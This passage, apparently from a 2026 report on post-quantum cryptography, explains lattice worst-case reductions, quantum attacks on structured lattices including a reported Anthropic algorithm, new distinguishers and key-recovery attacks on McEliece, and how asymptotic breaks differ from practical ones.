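2. She picks random lattice points in the box and splits each into the corner of its cell and a remainder. The point (34, 88) is in cell (3, 8) with remainder (4, 8). The point (75, 25) is in cell (7, 2) with remainder (5, 5).
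3. She gives the cell numbers to the SIS program, which finds a small combination that is zero modulo q. Here (3, 8) + (7, 2) = (10, 10), so she only has to add the two.
4. She combines the remainders in the same way and gets (9, 13). This is in the lattice, since 7 × 9 − 13 = 50.
5. She repeats this until she has n independent vectors, uses them to build a smaller box, and starts again.

The result of step 4 is always in the lattice, because the corners add up to a whole number of box edges. In the example, (30, 80) + (70, 20) = (100, 100). The result is short because the remainders are no longer than a cell and the coefficients are small.

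The SIS program works only on random instances. If the cells are large compared with the gaps between lattice points, each cell contains nearly the same number of points, so the cell numbers are almost uniformly random for any lattice. Eve can still use a program that fails on 99 per cent of random instances, because she can keep drawing new points.

She has to stop when the cells become about as small as the gaps. Her vectors are then still longer than the shortest possible by a factor polynomial in n. Daniele Micciancio and Oded Regev reduced this factor to about n in 2004.

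### Regev's quantum reduction

SIS is enough for hash functions and signatures, but public-key encryption needs LWE. In 2005 Regev proved that an LWE solver would give a quantum algorithm for GapSVP and SIVP on every lattice. The proof also uses the dual lattice, the set of vectors whose inner product with every vector of the original lattice is an integer.

1. Eve draws random vectors from the original lattice, following a bell-shaped distribution so wide that sampling is easy.
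2. She uses them to solve a problem in the dual lattice. Given a point x near an unknown dual vector y, she takes the inner product of x with one of her random vectors v. The inner product of v and y is a whole number, and the small gap between x and y adds a small error. The result is therefore a noisy equation about the coordinates of y. With many vectors v she has an LWE instance, and the solver gives her those coordinates modulo q. A few more rounds give her y itself.
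3. She prepares a quantum state that combines many dual vectors, each with a small random shift. She uses step 2 to erase the record of which dual vector each shifted point came from. A quantum Fourier transform then turns the state into a combination of vectors from the original lattice, with a narrower bell-shaped distribution than before.
4. She measures the state to get a shorter random vector. After collecting enough of these, she goes back to step 2.

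An ordinary computer can carry out step 2, but the result is useless. To make a point near a dual vector, Eve has to choose the dual vector first, so she already knows the answer. Step 2 is useful on a quantum computer because erasing that answer lets the parts of the state interfere.

Regev's final factor is about n·q/σ, where σ is the typical size of the errors, and the proof requires σ to be at least about 2√n. Yilei Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024) announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE and used Regev's reduction to extend it to GapSVP and SIVP on all lattices, within a factor of about n^4.5. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the algorithm's ninth step. Olejnik, in *Shockwaves in security community, but post-quantum cryptography not broken after all*, quotes Chen's note that the claim no longer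 holds.

Chris Peikert found a reduction in 2009 that needs no quantum computer. It covers only GapSVP and requires a modulus of about n/2 bits, or 256 bits for n = 512, compared with the 12 bits ML-KEM uses. In 2013 Zvika Brakerski and four colleagues, including Peikert and Regev, reduced the modulus to polynomial size, but they based the hardness of LWE with n unknowns on lattices of only about √n dimensions. For n = 1,024, that is about 32 dimensions, and a laptop can find the shortest vector in a lattice that small almost at once.

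### Where the guarantee runs out

Exact SVP is NP-hard, at least under randomised reductions, but these theorems concern much larger approximation factors, so they do not base encryption on NP-hardness.

| Factor γ | Value for n = 500 | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|
| Any constant | The same | GapSVP is NP-hard |
| √n | 22 | GapSVP is in both NP and coNP |
| About n or more | 500 or more | Hardness here would make SIS and LWE hard |
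| 2^(n/2) | About 10^75 | LLL solves approximate SVP in polynomial time |

A problem in both NP and coNP can't be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which few researchers believe. In 2004 Dorit Aharonov and Regev showed that GapSVP is in both classes for approximation factors of about √n and above. The hardness that lattice cryptography needs is therefore a separate assumption that a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't establish.

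The theorems don't support the key sizes in use, either. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard, has 512 unknowns, and the errors in its key lie between −3 and 3. Regev's proof needs errors of about 45. If the designers raised them to that size and kept q at 3,329, the approximation factor in his proof would be about 38,000, ignoring logarithms. Experiments that Nicolas Gama and Phong Nguyen published in 2008 imply that LLL usually achieves a factor of about 12,000 on a random lattice of that dimension. Some lattices may be harder than random ones, but no security estimate relies on them.

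The number of times a reduction runs the solver also matters. Suppose it ran the solver n^5 times, which is 2^45 for n = 512, and someone broke the scheme in 2^128 steps. The reduction would then solve the worst-case problem in 2^173 steps. The fastest known method already finds the exact shortest vector in about 2^(0.292n) steps, or 2^150, though this running time rests on unproved estimates. So the break wouldn't contradict anything people believe about lattices.

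The worst-case problem is only assumed to be hard, and algorithms for it are still improving. The best proved running time for exact SVP on every lattice was about 2^n in 2015, and *Gaussian Difference Dynamics* (2026) lowers it to less than 2^(n/2). Both bounds are exponential, but nobody has proved that exact SVP requires exponential time.

Designers choose key sizes from the best known attacks, and use the reductions to check that their method of generating keys has no flaw of its own. Defenders of the reductions don't usually claim that the reductions set key sizes. Merkle and Hellman had no such check for their knapsacks, and their method of generating keys was flawed. If random SIS had a similar flaw, Ajtai's reduction would turn it into a fast algorithm for finding short vectors in all lattices, which people have looked for since the 1980s.

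The reductions have also pointed to a real danger. Regev's proof requires errors to exceed √n, and in 2011 Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge found a subexponential attack that works when the errors are well below √n and Eve has enough equations. ML-KEM has small errors, but it reveals too few equations for this attack.

The reductions cover all lattices, so finding some easy ones does not weaken their guarantee. An attacker would also have to solve the problem on the hardest lattices. The *BDD note* makes this point about a class of lattice problems that LLL and a simple rounding method solve in polynomial time.

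### Lattices with a ring inside

An LWE key for 512 unknowns involves a matrix of 512 × 512 random numbers. To save space and time, most practical schemes replace it with a few polynomials from a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. This ring consists of polynomials of degree below n with whole-number coefficients, where n is a power of two and X^n equals −1.

Multiplying by X in such a ring shifts every coefficient one place and changes the sign of the one that wraps around to the front. For n = 4, it turns (1, 0, 2, −1) into (1, 1, 0, 2). In an ideal lattice, multiplying any element by any ring element gives another element of the lattice. A module lattice of rank k has the same property but consists of lists of ring elements. It has k independent directions over the ring and kn dimensions in total. ML-KEM uses n = 256 and describes its matrix with k² polynomials, where k is 2, 3 or 4.

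The saving is large. The public key of ML-KEM-512 takes 800 bytes, while the smallest version of FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme, needs 9,616.

The symmetry also makes some problems easier. Eve can turn a single short vector in an ideal lattice over one of these rings into n independent vectors of the same length by repeatedly multiplying it by X. A simple formula gives the length of the shortest vector to within a factor of √n, so GapSVP with that factor becomes trivial.

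Structured schemes have their own reductions. In 2010 Vadim Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev proved that random instances of Ring-LWE, which uses single ring elements, are at least as hard as the worst ideal lattices over the same ring. In 2015 Adeline Langlois and Damien Stehlé published a similar theorem for Module-LWE and module lattices. But these worst cases include only lattices with the same structure, so an algorithm that exploits the ring could make the guarantee worthless without making problems on ordinary lattices any easier.

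NP-hardness results exist for structured lattices too. *SVP∞ Is NP-Hard for Power-of-two Cyclotomic Ideals* (2026) covers the ring the standards use, with the length of a vector defined as its largest coordinate. Like the earlier results, it concerns finding the exact shortest vector, whereas the reductions give a guarantee only if approximating it is also hard.

### Quantum attacks on ideal lattices

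In 2016 Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas, Peikert and Regev analysed an attack on principal ideals, which consist of all the multiples of one ring element, called a generator. A quantum computer can find a generator in polynomial time with a method related to Shor's algorithm. That generator is usually enormous, but Cramer and colleagues showed how to shrink it.

The smaller ring of numbers a + b√2 shows the idea. Suppose the quantum computer returns the generator 181 + 128√2. Multiplying a generator by a unit (an element whose inverse is also in the ring) gives another generator of the same ideal. The number 1 + √2 is a unit because (1 + √2)(√2 − 1) = 1.

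1. Eve computes the size of her generator twice, once with √2 and once with −√2 in its place. She gets about 362 and 0.0193, a ratio of about 18,700.
2. Each factor of 1 + √2 multiplies this ratio by about 5.83. Taking logarithms, she finds that 18,700 is about 5.83^5.58.
3. She rounds 5.58 to 6 and divides her generator by (1 + √2)^6. The result is 2√2 − 1, which is a very short generator.

A ring of higher degree has many independent units, and their logarithms form a lattice. Finding the right combination of units is normally hard. But for cyclotomic rings of prime-power order, which include the power-of-two ones, mathematicians already knew an explicit set of units whose logarithms are nearly perpendicular, so rounding works. The attack broke several early schemes in which the private key was an unusually short generator.

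For principal ideals in general, the attack achieves an approximation factor of about 2^(√n), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. In 2017 Cramer, Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski extended the attack to all ideals by first multiplying the given ideal by another to make the product principal. No known polynomial-time quantum algorithm achieves as small a factor on unstructured lattices.

These results didn't break Ring-LWE, because its reduction starts from polynomial approximation factors, which are far smaller than 2^(√n). Even breaking ideal lattices wouldn't automatically break Ring-LWE, since solving it involves module lattices of rank at least 2. But the attacks did exploit ring structure that ordinary lattices lack.

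### Anthropic's algorithm

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, two weeks after sharing the results with several members of CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such findings. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some module-lattice problems, including versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. For rank k and degree n, the algorithm runs in time n^(poly(k)·log n), up to factors polynomial in the input length.

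With k fixed and all constants set to one, doubling the degree n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log n) only from 2^64 to 2^81. The same change roughly doubles the exponents of the best earlier attacks.

As Ryan explains, the earlier attacks don't use the extra structure of a structured lattice, while the new one uses the ring structure to run faster. CIRG's bound covers only power-of-two cyclotomic rings, and the speedup appears as the degree grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising the rank, which makes the new attack much slower. At these sizes, it needs far more computation than the older attacks.

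FN-DSA, a signature standard based on a related problem called NTRU, instead uses lattices with a basis of the form (1, h), (0, q), where h is the quotient of two secret polynomials with small coefficients (*Bounding the security of the FALCON signature scheme*, 2026). The rank therefore stays at 2, and the higher security level comes from doubling the degree from 512 to 1,024. The new algorithm gains most from increases in degree, though Ryan doesn't consider FN-DSA broken either.

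The designers of NTRU Prime, which OpenSSH uses, had avoided cyclotomic rings because they worried that attackers would exploit the extra symmetries. They used polynomials where X^p equals X + 1 for a prime p instead. CIRG's bound doesn't cover that ring, but the method might still be adapted to it.

The reductions of Lyubashevsky, Langlois and their colleagues are still correct, so random instances are still at least as hard as the worst structured lattices. But through the reduction, a quantum algorithm that solves Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time also solves the worst-case problem behind it. Where the new algorithm applies, the guarantee has lost its value against quantum attackers. According to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes, Anthropic said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two main standards.

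### Unstructured lattices

Anthropic reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG adds that other findings in the collection strengthen the theoretical foundations of unstructured systems, and it treats all this as meaningful evidence for their security. A failed search is stronger evidence if the searchers tried hard. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they attempted and how much effort they put into each system.

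Another quantum result came closer to unstructured LWE. In the dihedral coset problem, Eve receives quantum states that each combine two values differing by a hidden amount, and she has to find that amount. LWE is equivalent to suitable versions of this problem. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) solves a version with many coordinates and a modulus that has only small prime factors. ChatGPT found the main result in July in a conversation with the paper's author. The algorithm doesn't break standard LWE, because it needs quasi-polynomially many states and the known reduction from LWE supplies only polynomially many clean ones. An algorithm that needs fewer states, or a reduction that supplies more clean ones, could close that gap and break standard LWE.

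A more ambitious claim about the same problem had failed in August. Daniel Simon had announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, but Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that it could not solve the dihedral coset problem, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). The algorithm discards information needed to solve the problem, so no repair to Simon's analysis could make it work.

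Ordinary computers made some progress on LWE this year as well. In September Xuyuan Han, Yiming Gao and Hu proved that unstructured LWE takes time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) or less in two cases:

- the modulus is polynomial in n, and the errors are smaller than any fixed power of n
- the errors are polynomial in n, and the modulus is quasi-polynomial.

Their algorithm needs only slightly more than n equations, so a scheme can't avoid it by publishing few equations, which is how ML-KEM avoids Arora and Ge's attack. But neither case includes a polynomial modulus with errors above √n, where Regev's theorem connects LWE to lattice problems with polynomial approximation factors. The improvement also grows extremely slowly, since ln ln n is about 1.9 for n = 1,000 and only 2.6 for n = 1,000,000. The algorithm doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM, because the analysis requires independent equations.

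The refutation of ETH led to a different classical attack, on structured lattices, which appears in the document ChatGPT wrote with prompting from Smart. In the main case, the secret consists of zeros and ones, the modulus is a power of two, and the errors are uniform over W consecutive whole numbers.

Eve replaces the modulus with a smaller power of two, about 4W to 8W. This keeps the equations valid and leaves only one plausible secret, except with probability at most 2^(−n). She then writes ring multiplication as a network with about n·log W wires and searches for the secret with the October counting method. The attack takes subexponential time if log W grows more slowly than √(log n).

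This assumes the counting theorem holds as stated in the preprints. ML-KEM doesn't fit the main case because its secrets take more than two values and its modulus is prime, which leaves Eve no smaller divisor to switch to. The document extends the method to other secrets and moduli under further assumptions, but says that it gives no practical attack.

Aaronson expects the field to fall back on unstructured LWE despite its larger keys. He recalls asking people in 2022, when NIST chose its structured schemes, "why dance on the ledge?", and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him. Unstructured lattices would remove the ring, but a fast algorithm for lattices in general would still break both kinds of scheme. CIRG therefore recommends that NIST also standardise public-key systems with more diverse designs, even if they are less efficient.

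## Decoding random codes and the survival of McEliece encryption

The McEliece scheme, designed by Robert McEliece in 1978, is the oldest public-key encryption scheme that may still be safe from quantum computers. It is based on error-correcting codes, which engineers use to repair messages when noise flips some of the bits, rather than on lattices or number theory. For more than forty years, attacks on it did little more than force users to choose longer keys, but researchers have made much faster progress since 2024.

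### Codes and syndromes

The strings in a linear code are exactly those that obey certain parity rules. For example, take the 7-bit strings in which each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

- bits 1, 3, 5 and 7 (rule 1)
- bits 2, 3, 6 and 7 (rule 2)
- bits 4, 5, 6 and 7 (rule 4).

Sixteen strings, called codewords, obey all three rules, so each codeword can carry four bits of information. One of them is 1110000. If noise flips its fifth bit, the result is 1110100, which breaks rules 1 and 4. The list of broken rules is called the syndrome. Here the numbers of the broken rules add up to 5, the position of the error.

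The syndrome depends only on the errors, because the codeword breaks no rules. Syndrome decoding is the problem of finding a set of w errors that produces a given syndrome. Richard Hamming designed the 7-bit code to make this easy for a single error. If the rules are random and the code is long, Gaussian elimination still finds some set of errors quickly, but the set is usually far too large. As in LWE, the difficulty is finding a small one.

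In 1978 Elwyn Berlekamp, McEliece and Henk van Tilborg proved that syndrome decoding is NP-complete. This result concerns only the hardest instances. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a worst-case reduction for random codes, but it works only at extreme error rates and doesn't cover those used in public-key encryption. Code-based encryption therefore has no guarantee comparable to Regev's theorem for lattices.

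### McEliece's disguise

McEliece used Goppa codes, which have a fast decoder. To make one, Bob chooses n different elements α₁, …, αₙ of the field GF(2^m) and a polynomial g of degree t that is nonzero at all of them. A string is a codeword if the sum of 1/(X − αᵢ), over the positions i where the string has a 1, is zero modulo g. This condition is equivalent to at most mt parity rules, so a codeword carries k = n − mt bits or slightly more. Anyone who knows g and the αᵢ can correct t errors.

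1. Bob writes his code as a k × n matrix G, whose rows generate all the codewords. He multiplies it by a random invertible matrix S, shuffles the columns with a permutation P, and publishes the product SGP.
2. Alice multiplies her k-bit message by the public matrix to get a codeword, then flips t random bits.
3. Bob undoes the shuffle, corrects the errors with his decoder, and undoes S.

Classic McEliece, the modern version, puts the message into the error pattern instead and sends only its syndrome. Its smallest parameter set, with n = 3,488 and t = 64, has a 96-byte ciphertext and a 261,120-byte public key.

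The usual security proof assumes that decoding a random code is hard and that nobody can efficiently tell Bob's disguised code from a random one. *Amortized Locally Decodable Codes* (2025) states these two assumptions separately. If both are true, Eve wouldn't notice if a random code replaced Bob's, and she can't decode a random code.

The second assumption could be false without making the scheme insecure, since Eve might recognise a Goppa code and still be unable to decrypt. *Classic McEliece* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2024) therefore relies only on the claim that nobody can recover a random message from its ciphertext.

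### Sixty years of guessing

The standard attack on random codes is information-set decoding, which Eugene Prange published in 1962. Eve picks k positions, assumes they contain no errors, and uses the parity rules to work out the rest of the codeword. If the result differs from what she received in too many places, she picks another k positions.

In the 7-bit example, k is 4. If Eve trusts bits 3, 5, 6 and 7 of 1110100, the rules give 0111100, which she rejects because it differs from 1110100 in two places. If she trusts bits 1, 3, 6 and 7, she gets 1110000, which differs in only one place.

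An attempt succeeds if every error falls outside the k trusted positions. In the smallest version of Classic McEliece, each of the 64 errors has about a 22 per cent chance of falling outside them, and the chance that all 64 do is about one in 2^143. Solving the equations takes about 2^30 bit operations per attempt, so the whole attack takes about 2^173.

Later methods let a few errors fall in the trusted positions. Jacques Stern's method splits these positions into two halves, lists the likely error patterns in each, and looks for a pair that matches. Alexander May, Alexander Meurer and Enrico Thomae built the pattern from two overlapping pieces. This gives many ways to write the same pattern, and Eve needs to find only one. Anja Becker, Antoine Joux, May and Meurer created even more ways by allowing pairs of errors that cancel when the pieces are added.

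The table gives the time needed to find the codeword nearest to an arbitrary n-bit string, for random codes with the hardest ratio of k to n.

| Method | Year | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Prange | 1962 | 2^(0.121n) |
| Stern | 1989 | 2^(0.117n) |
| May, Meurer and Thomae | 2011 | 2^(0.112n) |
| Becker, Joux, May and Meurer | 2012 | 2^(0.102n) |
| May and Ozerov | 2015 | 2^(0.097n) |
| Both and May | 2017 | 2^(0.095n) |

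The exponent has fallen by about a fifth. The newer methods gain even less against McEliece, because fewer than 2 per cent of the bits in its codewords are wrong. For codes like McEliece's, Prange's method takes roughly (n/(n − k))^t steps. Later improvements have changed only lower-order terms in the exponent, according to *Structural analysis of McEliece asymptotically better than generic decoding*.

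Those terms still matter at real key sizes. Decoding at the smallest Classic McEliece size takes about 2^151 operations, about 2^22 times fewer than with Prange's algorithm, according to Ivezic's *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (2026). A quantum computer could roughly halve the exponent by using Grover's search algorithm to find a good set of positions.

McEliece originally suggested n = 1,024, k = 524 and t = 50, partly because these parameters allowed about 10^149 possible Goppa polynomials, as *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) recounts. In 2008 Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Christiane Peters improved Stern's attack enough to break a ciphertext of this size in about a week on 200 processors. For 128-bit security they proposed n = 2,960, k = 2,288 and 57 errors, which increased the compressed public key from about 33 kilobytes to 192.

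### Codes with too much structure

Many people tried other codes because McEliece's keys are large. In 1986 Harald Niederreiter proposed using generalised Reed-Solomon codes, which correct more errors than Goppa codes of the same size and so allow shorter keys. Vladimir Sidelnikov and Sergey Shestakov broke this version in 1992.

In a generalised Reed-Solomon code, the ith symbol of a codeword is vᵢ·f(αᵢ), where f is a polynomial of degree below k and the vᵢ are fixed nonzero numbers. If Eve multiplies two codewords symbol by symbol, she gets the values of a polynomial of degree at most 2k − 2. With k = 20, all such products span only 39 dimensions, whereas those from a long random code would span 210. Changing the basis or shuffling the symbols doesn't affect this number, so neither hides the structure.

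Later designers tried to mask Reed-Solomon codes more thoroughly, or instead used algebraic-geometry codes or specially structured relatives of Goppa codes. *Full Structure Recovery of Linearized Reed-Solomon Codes* (2026) lists successful attacks on many of these designs. In July, *An Attack on High Rate McEliece Cryptosystems Using Generalized Reed Solomon Codes* (2026) added an attack on a version whose mask combines columns in pairs.

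Goppa codes are closely related to the broken codes. Each one consists of the codewords of a generalised Reed-Solomon code over GF(2^m) whose symbols are all 0 or 1. Keeping only these codewords hides most, but not all, of the structure.

### Recognising a Goppa code

In 2011 Jean-Charles Faugère and colleagues found an efficient way to distinguish Goppa codes from random ones when the rate, k/n, is close to 1. A 2023 method also works only for such high-rate codes, according to *The Tangent Space Attack* (2025). Neither method affected McEliece encryption at the usual sizes. But this year Magali Bardet, Axel Lemoine and Jean-Pierre Tillich broke CFS, a signature scheme that uses very high-rate Goppa codes.

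Hugues Randriambololona's 2024 distinguisher was the first to work in subexponential time on the codes used for encryption, though its analysis assumed an unproved estimate about random codes. *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, August 2026) gives a distinguisher that runs in time n^(O(log n)) and needs no such assumption.

Their idea resembles a fact about points in a plane. Five points usually lie on exactly one conic, such as an ellipse or a parabola. A sixth point chosen at random almost never lies on that conic, but it must if all six points were taken from the same conic. The columns of McEliece's public matrix similarly lie on a hidden curve in many dimensions. Multiplying by S only changes the coordinates and P only reorders the points, so the columns still lie on such a curve.

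1. Eve sets one column aside.
2. She finds all polynomials of a certain degree that vanish, along with several of their derivatives, at every other column.
3. She checks whether they also vanish at the column she set aside.

For a Goppa code, Eve's polynomials always pass the test. Along the curve, each one becomes a polynomial in one variable with more zeros than a nonzero polynomial of its degree can have, so it must be zero everywhere on the curve. For a random matrix, the test fails with constant probability, and Eve can repeat it with other columns.

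Ivezic reports that the test would take an estimated 2^114 to 2^124 operations for the five Classic McEliece sizes, compared with 2^151 to 2^287 for decoding. Longer keys were an adequate response to the 2008 attack, but they add very little to the work this test requires. The test would also need at least 13 exabytes of memory.

Ghoshal and colleagues arrived at the main results without AI, after failing to build a system for looking up database entries privately. They then used OpenAI's Codex to check the results, improve the concrete efficiency, draft some of the proofs and code the experiments.

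### From recognition to key recovery

A distinguisher threatens users only if someone can extend it to recover keys or messages, as *Distinguishers for Skew and Linearized Reed-Solomon Codes* (2026) points out. Before 2024, the best known way to recover a key at the smallest Classic McEliece size would have taken more than 2^3000 operations. In June 2026, *A Heuristic Subexponential Attack on the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Briaud, Lemoine and colleagues, 2026) proposed a faster key-recovery attack. The Classic McEliece team (2026) replied that the attack's distinguishing step alone would take between 2^454 and 2^610 operations, depending on the method.

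The August distinguisher soon led to much lower estimates. Vedenev (2026), in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*, described a key-recovery attack that needs essentially a single run of the distinguisher. Apon (2026), in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, objected that the first version treated certain equations as independent, which experiments on small Goppa codes contradicted. Vedenev has since revised the attack, and the October version is estimated to take 2^89.9 to 2^98.6 operations, according to Fernandez.

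Fernandez notes that the published figures for a single run can differ by about thirty bits, depending on how memory is counted. Another analysis, by Weis, gives 2^89 to 2^98 operations per run if memory is ignored, and 2^117 to 2^128 if it is counted by the rule in Classic McEliece's security guide. Recovering a key might take one run or more than a thousand. Each run would need at least 100 terabytes of memory and take between 7 and 420 years on the machine Weis considered. The estimates also assume that the equations behave as they did in tests with at most ten million unknowns, whereas a full-size attack has at least 270 billion.

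So far, people have recovered only much smaller keys. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi has published some as challenges. In November, Chai and Fan solved one with n = 511 and t = 17, using about 200 hours of GPU time (*Packing Stern into L2*, 2026). They used a version of Stern's method to collect 43,117 codewords with 35 ones each. For any such codeword, the product of (X − αᵢ) over the positions of the ones has derivative g². The resulting equations for the hidden code took 39 seconds to solve. The key had 153 parity rules, compared with at least 768 in Classic McEliece.

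### Hardness or neglect

Progress on decoding random codes has been limited, probably because the problem is hard. Researchers have worked on decoding since before public-key cryptography existed, and their many published improvements have all been small.

The evidence that the disguise is secure is weaker. *A new approach based on quadratic forms to attack the McEliece cryptosystem* (2023) described a consensus that attacks on the algebraic structure required far more computation than decoding, so designers chose key sizes based only on the difficulty of decoding. Few products used the scheme, so people had little practical reason to question this consensus. When more researchers examined it, the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^3000 to around 2^100 within about two years.

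The August distinguisher also uses old mathematics. Ivezic traces its main tools to 1878, 1936 and 1954, so someone could have found it soon after McEliece published his scheme. But the attacks on Reed-Solomon variants show that capable people had been studying hidden codes since at least 1992. The same researchers often tried their methods on Goppa codes and made much less progress. Neglect explains part of the scheme's long survival, but Goppa codes also hide their structure better than the alternatives that were broken.

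### The standards

In March 2025 NIST chose HQC over Classic McEliece. According to Ivezic, NIST cited McEliece's large keys and limited interest in using the scheme, and did not question its security. ISO/IEC (2026) added Classic McEliece to an international encryption standard in June 2026, along with ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, but left out McEliece's smallest parameter set.

The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, had recommended Classic McEliece since 2020. On September 29 it advised against using the scheme in new developments, though it said there is no practical attack on the sizes it recommends. It now accepts Classic McEliece only when combined with a classical scheme, and expects to revise its advice in early 2027. A quantum computer would break the usual classical schemes, so such a combination protects long-term secrets only if Classic McEliece remains secure. The Mullvad VPN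 service combines it with ML-KEM instead, so an attacker would have to break both a code-based scheme and a lattice-based one.

HQC avoids the second assumption because it doesn't hide a code. Bob publishes a random polynomial h and the polynomial s = x + hy, where x and y are secret polynomials with very few nonzero coefficients. All the coefficients are bits, and exponents are taken modulo n.

1. Alice encodes her message as a codeword c of a public code that anyone can decode.
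2. She picks sparse polynomials r₁, r₂ and e, and sends u = r₁ + h·r₂ and v = c + s·r₂ + e.
3. Bob computes v + uy. The terms containing h cancel, leaving c + x·r₂ + r₁·y + e. The last three terms have few enough ones for the public decoder to remove them.

Eve can run the same decoder, but without y she has far too many errors to correct. The BSI says the new attacks on McEliece do not affect HQC. HQC's smallest public key takes 2,241 bytes, less than a hundredth of Classic McEliece's. The key is this small because one polynomial describes a whole matrix, as in structured lattices. Fernandez thinks cryptographers should watch this structure for the same reason. NIST has not yet published the HQC standard, and Ivezic doesn't expect it before 2027.

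## Asymptotic breaks and practical breaks

A hardness assumption is a claim about inputs that grow without limit, but deployed systems use keys of fixed sizes. An algorithm can refute the assumption and still be slower than older attacks at every size in use. An attack could also recover any 256-bit key in an afternoon without refuting the assumption, because a result at one size can't contradict a claim about the limit.

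Theorists call an algorithm galactic if it outperforms other algorithms only on inputs far larger than anyone will ever use. The input size at which it starts to outperform them is its crossover point.

### Two formulas without their constants

The next two calculations are illustrations that set every hidden constant to 1.

The Bochum algorithm for elliptic curves over b-bit prime fields would then take 2^(b/(log₂ b)^(1/4)) steps. For a 256-bit curve, log₂ b is 8 and its fourth root is about 1.68, which gives about 2^152 steps. Pollard's rho takes 2^128 steps, which makes it almost 20 million times faster. The Bochum algorithm is faster only when the fourth root is above 2, which requires a curve of more than 65,536 bits. At that size both attacks take about 2^32,768 steps, too many for either to be practical.

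The result depends heavily on the constant in the exponent. If it were 1/2, the formula would give 2^76 steps for a 256-bit curve, and a government could probably break one. If it were 2, the crossover point would rise from 65,536 bits to 2^256 bits. The three-step method described earlier is closer to the second case, because solving its linear equations alone takes about 2^(2b/m) steps, with m about (log₂ b)^(1/4), so the constant is at least 2.

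The second illustration is n^(log₂ n), the form of the running time of Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256, which gives 2^64 steps, a number ordinary computers can manage. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack, then estimated how many operations it would need. But even under assumptions that favour the attacker, CIRG found that 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards.

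### Degree and rank

The simple formula is so far off because it leaves out the rank k. The full running time is n^(poly(k)·log n), ignoring some smaller factors. If p is the value of poly(k), the attack takes about 2^(64p) steps at n = 256. For this to exceed 2^1000, p must be at least 16.

The attack is quasi-polynomial only if k stays fixed while the degree n grows. ML-KEM instead keeps n at 256 and raises k from 2 to 4, so moving to a higher security level changes only p. When n is fixed, the exponents of the older attacks are roughly proportional to k. If p grows faster than k, the new attack becomes slower relative to them at each level. As an illustration, if p were k⁴, the attack would take 2^1024 steps on the smallest version and 2^16,384 on the largest, while the designers' targets rise only from 2^128 to 2^256. CIRG recommends using the highest security level that each application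 can support, which for these standards also means the highest rank.

FN-DSA doubles the degree instead of raising the rank, so growing n is the right comparison. Between its two levels, the exponent in CIRG's formula rises from 81p to 100p, an increase of less than a quarter, although the designers aimed for about twice as many bits of security. If p is large, attacks on both levels could still be far from feasible. Ryan adds that the modulus and the size of the errors, which don't appear in the formula, also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds.

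### Practical breaks without a refutation

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours by trying keys. This ended the cipher's useful life without any new mathematics.

A better algorithm can also do this while leaving the hardness assumption intact. Consider a hypothetical attack that takes N^(1/3) steps in an elliptic-curve group of N points, where Pollard's rho takes N^(1/2). For a 256-bit curve, the work would fall from 2^128 steps to about 2^85. At 10^21 steps a second, the attack would take about 14 hours instead of eleven billion years. It would still take exponential time, about 2^(b/3) steps for a b-bit curve, and users could restore the old security level by moving to 384-bit curves. If an attack needed only the square root of Pollard's work, a 256-bit curve would offer 64 bits of security, and users would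 need 512-bit curves to get back to 128.

Cook discusses a rumoured N^(1/3) attack. He estimates that the energy to break one 256-bit key this way might cost about $100 million, though his rough calculations range from $10 million to $1 billion. At that price, whether an attack is practical depends on the victim. Cook quotes the Bitcoin researcher Justin Drake, who told people with less than $10 million in assets that they didn't need to act.

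A step count can leave out the most demanding part of an attack. Pollard's rho needs little memory, but an attack that had to store 2^85 points of 32 bytes each would need more than a million zettabytes, so nobody could run it. A step count can also leave out preparation. Cryptographers have known since 2012 that about 2^171 steps of preparation can produce a table of about 2^85 entries for a 256-bit curve, after which each key on that curve takes only about 2^85 steps to break. This is no threat, because the preparation takes far longer than breaking a single key with Pollard's rho. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) therefore asks what the rumoured attack needs besides a public key. It might need many signatures from one device, or a giant table computed once.

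Smaller improvements matter when a scheme has little security margin. Making an attack a thousand times faster removes about ten bits of security. For a 160-bit curve, this would reduce the work from the 2^80 listed on ecdlp.live to 2^70, while a 256-bit curve would still require about 2^118.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found a new key-recovery attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. Cryptography Engineering (2026) discusses it alongside an improved attack on a weakened version of AES. The HAWK attack still takes exponential time, according to The Hacker News (2026), but it lowered the estimated security of the scheme's parameter sets. The two larger sets are still impractical to attack. The model developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000.

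### From theory to records

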